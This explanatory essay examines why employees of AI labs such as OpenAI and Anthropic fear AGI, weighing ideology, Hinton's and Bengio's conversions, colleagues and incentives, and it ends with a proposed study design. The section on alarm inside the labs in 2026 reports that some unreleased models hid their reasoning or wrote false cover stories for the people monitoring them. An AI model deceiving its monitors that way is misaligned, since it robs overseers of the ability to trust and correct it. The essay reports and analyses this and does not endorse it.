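Some writers think the labs select for a whole worldview. In "The TESCREAL Bundle" (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the pursuit of AGI comes from a set of related ideologies, including transhumanism (the hope of using technology to surpass human limits), rationalism and effective altruism. They trace these ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics. Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI*, describes the belief in AGI at OpenAI as close to a religion.

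Shultz (2026) applies a similar criticism to Anthropic in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*. He cites a New York Times investigation that traced Dario Amodei's involvement in effective altruism back to 2008. In a 2010 post for GiveWell, Amodei considered whether to give $10,000 to a group preventing tuberculosis in adults or to one vaccinating children in Africa. So he belonged to this network long before he co-founded Anthropic. But the post is about global health, so it is little evidence of where his views on AGI came from.

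Where an idea came from can explain how it reached someone, but not why they kept believing it. People who shared the ideology also reached opposite conclusions about the labs. Some effective altruists and rationalists founded or joined Anthropic, while others want all such companies to stop. The shared ideology may explain why both groups think AGI is dangerous, but it can't by itself explain why one group thinks Anthropic should build it.

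The critics disagree about the danger, which shows that a person can reject the labs' worldview and still share their fear. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* accuses Altman of a "pro-extinctionist agenda" and urges readers to act now to stop the race to superintelligence, which it describes as a real threat to the species. The science writer Philip Ball thinks the threat of extinction is a story that the industry has imposed on everyone else.

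Gao's account is also a problem for these critics. If most people at OpenAI have no strong belief about AGI, the ideology may be held by the founders and some senior researchers, but hardly by the whole workforce.

### Hinton and Bengio in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had heard the case for worrying about AI years before they accepted it. Neither came to that view through a fellowship or a lab's culture interview. Hinton had joined Google when it bought his company, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal.

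The New Statesman (2023) reported that Hinton had long assumed the learning method he helped to publish in 1986 could not produce anything better than a brain shaped by millions of years of evolution. He said in The Spectator's *‘We may be history’* (2023) that he held this view for 49 of his 50 years in the field. Then he was shocked when PaLM, a language model built at Google, explained why a joke was funny. "I have suddenly switched my views," he said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2023).

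Besides the joke, two comparisons with the brain impressed Hinton, Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. A model such as GPT-4 has far fewer connections than a brain, yet he thought it knew roughly a thousand times as much as a person. And when one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can have it at once, whereas people have to teach each other slowly. PaLM had not tried to gain control of anything. Hinton's case that such ability was dangerous relied on the old argument from instrumental convergence, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to seek control.

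Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* gives a more detailed account of how he changed his mind. He recalls reading a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the danger of losing control of AI. He understood the argument, but it did not change his work. He thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to seem threatening.

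When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it worked. GPT-4 was then better at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks, and the improvement probably came without any new design principle. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He read more about AI safety only after that, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

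Bengio was unmoved by this argument in 2019 but alarmed by it in 2023, after seeing ChatGPT and GPT-4. Because the argument had stayed the same, his change of mind is about as close to a controlled test of the effect of exposure as a single case can be. The experience persuaded him that AGI was near, which made the existing arguments about its danger urgent.

Incentives can hardly explain Bengio's conversion. He told Time that it was psychologically hard to realise his life's work might be catastrophic, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". The influence of colleagues is harder to rule out. In that FAQ, Bengio said he had been interested in the topic for about a decade, while Hinton was in regular contact with his former student Ilya Sutskever, who was already worried.

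The two men are also famous partly because they changed their minds. Reporters had little reason to interview a professor whose views stayed much the same after trying GPT-4. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them and then led AI research at Meta, saw the same progress and publicly rejected their conclusion. So some experts with no tie to the safety community changed their minds because of the new models, but not all experts did.

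### Alarm inside the labs in 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside the two companies. They said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that the strongest unreleased models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some of these models apparently hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

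PaLM's joke and ChatGPT's fluency were evidence of ability, but a model that deceives its monitors is also evidence of danger, so staff no longer need to rely on argument alone to believe that AI is dangerous. If the reports of such deception are accurate, exposure to the models' behavior could now explain a fear that in 2014 came mainly from reading Nick Bostrom.

But people can be shocked without changing their beliefs. Mills doesn't report what her sources believed when they were hired, and staff who talk to a journalist about danger are probably more worried than their colleagues. Her sources also disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

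Two named employees come closer to describing a change of mind. In February 2026 Hieu Pham of OpenAI wrote, "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing," as quoted in Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*. The word "finally" suggests he already knew the argument and that something recent had made it more convincing, as ChatGPT did for Bengio. In September Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote, "For the first time, I am asking myself if things are moving too fast." He added that he wasn't sure.

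Clark posted this a few hours before Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic (Slashdot, *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings*, 2026), so he wasn't reacting to Coxon. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had just called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, 2026). Clark may have been responding to the company's latest models, to Pachocki or to both.

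The employees who backed Coxon over the following days are weaker evidence for exposure as the cause. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called his fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said his day job had been to work out how to stop AI from killing everyone. Zeteo asked what had taken them all so long. They may have held the belief for years and only become willing to state it publicly in September.

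People draw different conclusions even from direct evidence of misbehaviour. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts told Hall that the recorded incidents called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

### Colleagues

A researcher who had recently left a top AI company told CNN that anyone who spends a few hours among AI researchers in Silicon Valley finds that many are very worried, and that the subject comes up at parties. A new employee who hears this every weekend may become worried without seeing any experimental evidence. This may be reasonable, because the opinions of well-informed friends are also evidence.

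Gao wrote that leaders of large companies find it very hard to make employees believe anything in particular, and that most people at Amazon probably have no strong opinion about the future of delivery drones. OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year that Gao had been there. New staff from Google or Amazon brought their old culture and gathered in what Gao called "little googletowns and amazontowns".

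Socialisation may still be strong within a small team. If so, beliefs should cluster by team, even among people who have seen the same models. But Kovarik points out that people also choose teams that suit their beliefs, so finding such clusters inside a lab would not show whether people formed their beliefs before or after joining their teams.

Zarkesh gives the best evidence for socialisation, since he recognised his own motivated reasoning only after leaving Anthropic. He says the company was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, later meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually considered pushing the frontier forward desirable. Each change made it easier for the company to compete.

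The changes may also have been reasonable responses to what rivals were doing. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with some sacrifices, such as delaying its next large training run and moving capabilities researchers to safety work. He still thinks the labs need to slow down so that safety work can catch up. He lost faith in the company but kept his fear of AGI, so we can learn little from his case about where that fear comes from.

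### Money, status and self-image

A company that warns that its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are dangerous because they are works of genius. He thinks the industry's leaders now seem to believe it themselves. If he is right, a sales pitch has become a sincere belief, and asking people whether they are sincere would not reveal how the belief started.

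Other critics suspect "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. A leading lab can afford audits and safety teams that a start-up can't, so it might gain from strict rules. Zarkesh expects every lab's preferences on regulation to follow its competitive interests to some degree. He suggests that OpenAI may favour a limit based on perplexity partly because such a limit would suit the company.

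This is a good reason to look closely at the rules each company proposes, but it doesn't explain well why its staff are afraid. The OpenAI founders wrote about the danger in private emails before they had anything to sell, and Amodei's 2022 memo stayed inside Anthropic for four years. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express more fear in private. We would expect the reverse if they were exaggerating for publicity.

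Incentives can also push people towards reassuring views. Hinton told The Spectator that anyone who works for an organisation censors themselves, even if nobody tells them what to say. Bengio thinks researchers look for comforting arguments because they want to see their work as good. Several employees of frontier labs told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

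The most comfortable beliefs for someone who holds shares in a lab are that AGI is near, that the danger is real but manageable, and that their own company is the right one to manage it. The CNN reporter Allison Morrow, whom Shultz quotes, describes this thinking at Anthropic as wanting the "good guys" to control the technology. Fear of AGI helps the company as long as staff also trust the company, but becomes a reason to close it if they don't.

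Hubinger's public statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence does not fit this combination well, because it makes the danger sound less manageable than a shareholder would like. Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once the company sold shares to the public. But nobody is offering Thomas that trade, and giving up his shares would not by itself make anyone safer. Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's agreement is better evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing.

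So incentives probably explain much of people's belief that their own company should build AGI, some of what they say publicly about the danger, and less of what they privately fear.

### Early beliefs and later evidence

People who held a belief before they joined a lab did not get it from the lab's experiments, but they may still have had good reasons for it. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". The remark irritated Leo Szilard, who then thought of the nuclear chain reaction, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) recounts. No one had yet produced one, but Szilard had sound physical reasons to think it was possible.

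We remember Szilard because he was right, but many other confident predictions failed. An early belief deserves more credit if it led to predictions that could have proved false. The belief in scaling and Legg's forecast of computing power both met that standard. The belief that AGI would be hostile or uncontrollable had no comparable test for most of the period, so early believers had less support for their fear than for their timelines.

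Selection may even favour people because they read the evidence well. A researcher who recognised the significance of AlexNet in 2012 had a better reason to join DeepMind than one who did not. Evidence caused that researcher's belief, even though the belief came before the job.

Selection and exposure can also both shape one person's belief. When people see a new result, they should multiply their old odds by how much more likely the result is if their belief is true than if it is false. Suppose a result is four times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not (the figures here are invented). Someone who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, moves to 4 to 1, which is 80%. Someone who started at 5%, or 1 to 19, moves to 4 to 19, which is about 17%. Both have responded correctly to the same result, but only the first now thinks AGI is probably near.

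Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology may have been like the second person. In October 2014 he predicted that it would take at least twenty years of research for a machine to describe the content of an image. A month later, Google announced a program that wrote captions for photographs. Poggio told The New Yorker that the program was making automatic associations and did not understand the images, but added, "Maybe human intelligence is the same thing, in which case I am wrong."

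Now suppose that a lab hires only people who start at 50%, from a profession that mostly starts at 5%, and then shows them the result. Its staff end up at 80%, 75 points above where the profession started. If selection is counted first, it accounts for 45 of those points and exposure for 30. If exposure is counted first, it accounts for about 12 and selection for about 63. Neither order is more correct, so the share of a lab's agreement that is due to selection has no single value.

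Early believers are also unlikely to notice how exposure affects their beliefs. Someone who expected models to improve, and then saw them improve, will truthfully report no change of mind. The evidence still mattered if that person would have given up the belief had progress stalled.

### A study that could separate the causes

Everyone who applies to MATS has already chosen a safety programme, so a study of them would miss most of the people the labs hire. A better study would start with people applying to the labs themselves, including engineers, recruiters and accountants. Independent researchers would question them on the day they applied, before the company sent them anything to read, and promise that the company would never see their answers.

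The researchers would ask applicants separately when they expect AGI, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and whether the world would be better off if this company built AGI or if it didn't. Applicants would also write down what result over the next year would change their minds, so that the researchers could later check whether it did. The researchers would repeat the questions every six months for perhaps five years with the people the lab hired, those it rejected, those who declined an offer and those who left.

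A difference in beliefs between recruits on their first day and rejected candidates would point to screening, and one between recruits and people who declined an offer would point to self-selection. Comparing the beliefs of people who left with those of people who stayed would measure the effect of attrition.

To find the effect of the job, the researchers would subtract the rejected candidates' change from the recruits' change. Suppose that on the day they apply, the future recruits put the chance of catastrophe at 30% on average and the rejected candidates put it at 20%. Two years later the averages are 38% and 25% (all these figures are invented). The effect of the job is then:

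(38 − 30) − (25 − 20) = 3 percentage points

Of the final 13-point gap, ten points existed on the first day and three came from working there. The five-point rise among rejected candidates reflects what people learned from public progress in AI. Candidates who narrowly failed the interviews would make the fairest comparison, because they resemble the recruits most closely.

Those three points could still come from evidence, colleagues or money. To tell which, the researchers would need to know when each recruit first used each unreleased model, which team they were on and how much their unsold shares were worth. Ideally, the lab would stagger staff access to a new model in random order over a few weeks.

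| Explanation | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Selection | Large gaps on the first day and little change afterwards |
| Exposure | A jump soon after someone uses a new model, before colleagues without access change, with outsiders following once it is public |
| Socialisation | A slow drift towards the team's average, about as strong among recruiters as among engineers |
| Incentive | A change when someone receives an offer or shares, which fades after they leave and sell |

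The researchers would compare these results for each belief separately. Exposure could plausibly explain the belief that AGI is near, while selection or incentives explain the belief that the company should build it.

Some people would still hide what they think, but a method called randomised response can help. Each person privately flips a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore doesn't reveal what that person thinks, but the group's true share can be estimated. If 65% of the group say yes, about 50 percentage points come from people whose coin landed heads. The other 15 come from the half who told the truth, so the true share is about 30%. If the same people gave a different figure when they answered under their own names, the gap would show how far incentives affect what they say. The method only gives figures for groups, so it could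 supplement the repeated interviews but not replace them.

The study would have to be large. Suppose that estimates of the chance of catastrophe have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people, and that each person's answers two years apart correlate at 0.8. By a standard rule of thumb, detecting a three-point difference would require about 285 recruits and as many rejected candidates, and detecting a one-point difference would require about 2,560 of each. Anthropic has hired thousands of people since 2023, so samples of this size are feasible.

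Getting a lab to agree would be harder. It would have to let outside researchers contact its applicants, and to tell those researchers which employees had used which secret models. Even a perfect study that began in 2027 would come too late to study the founders and early staff.
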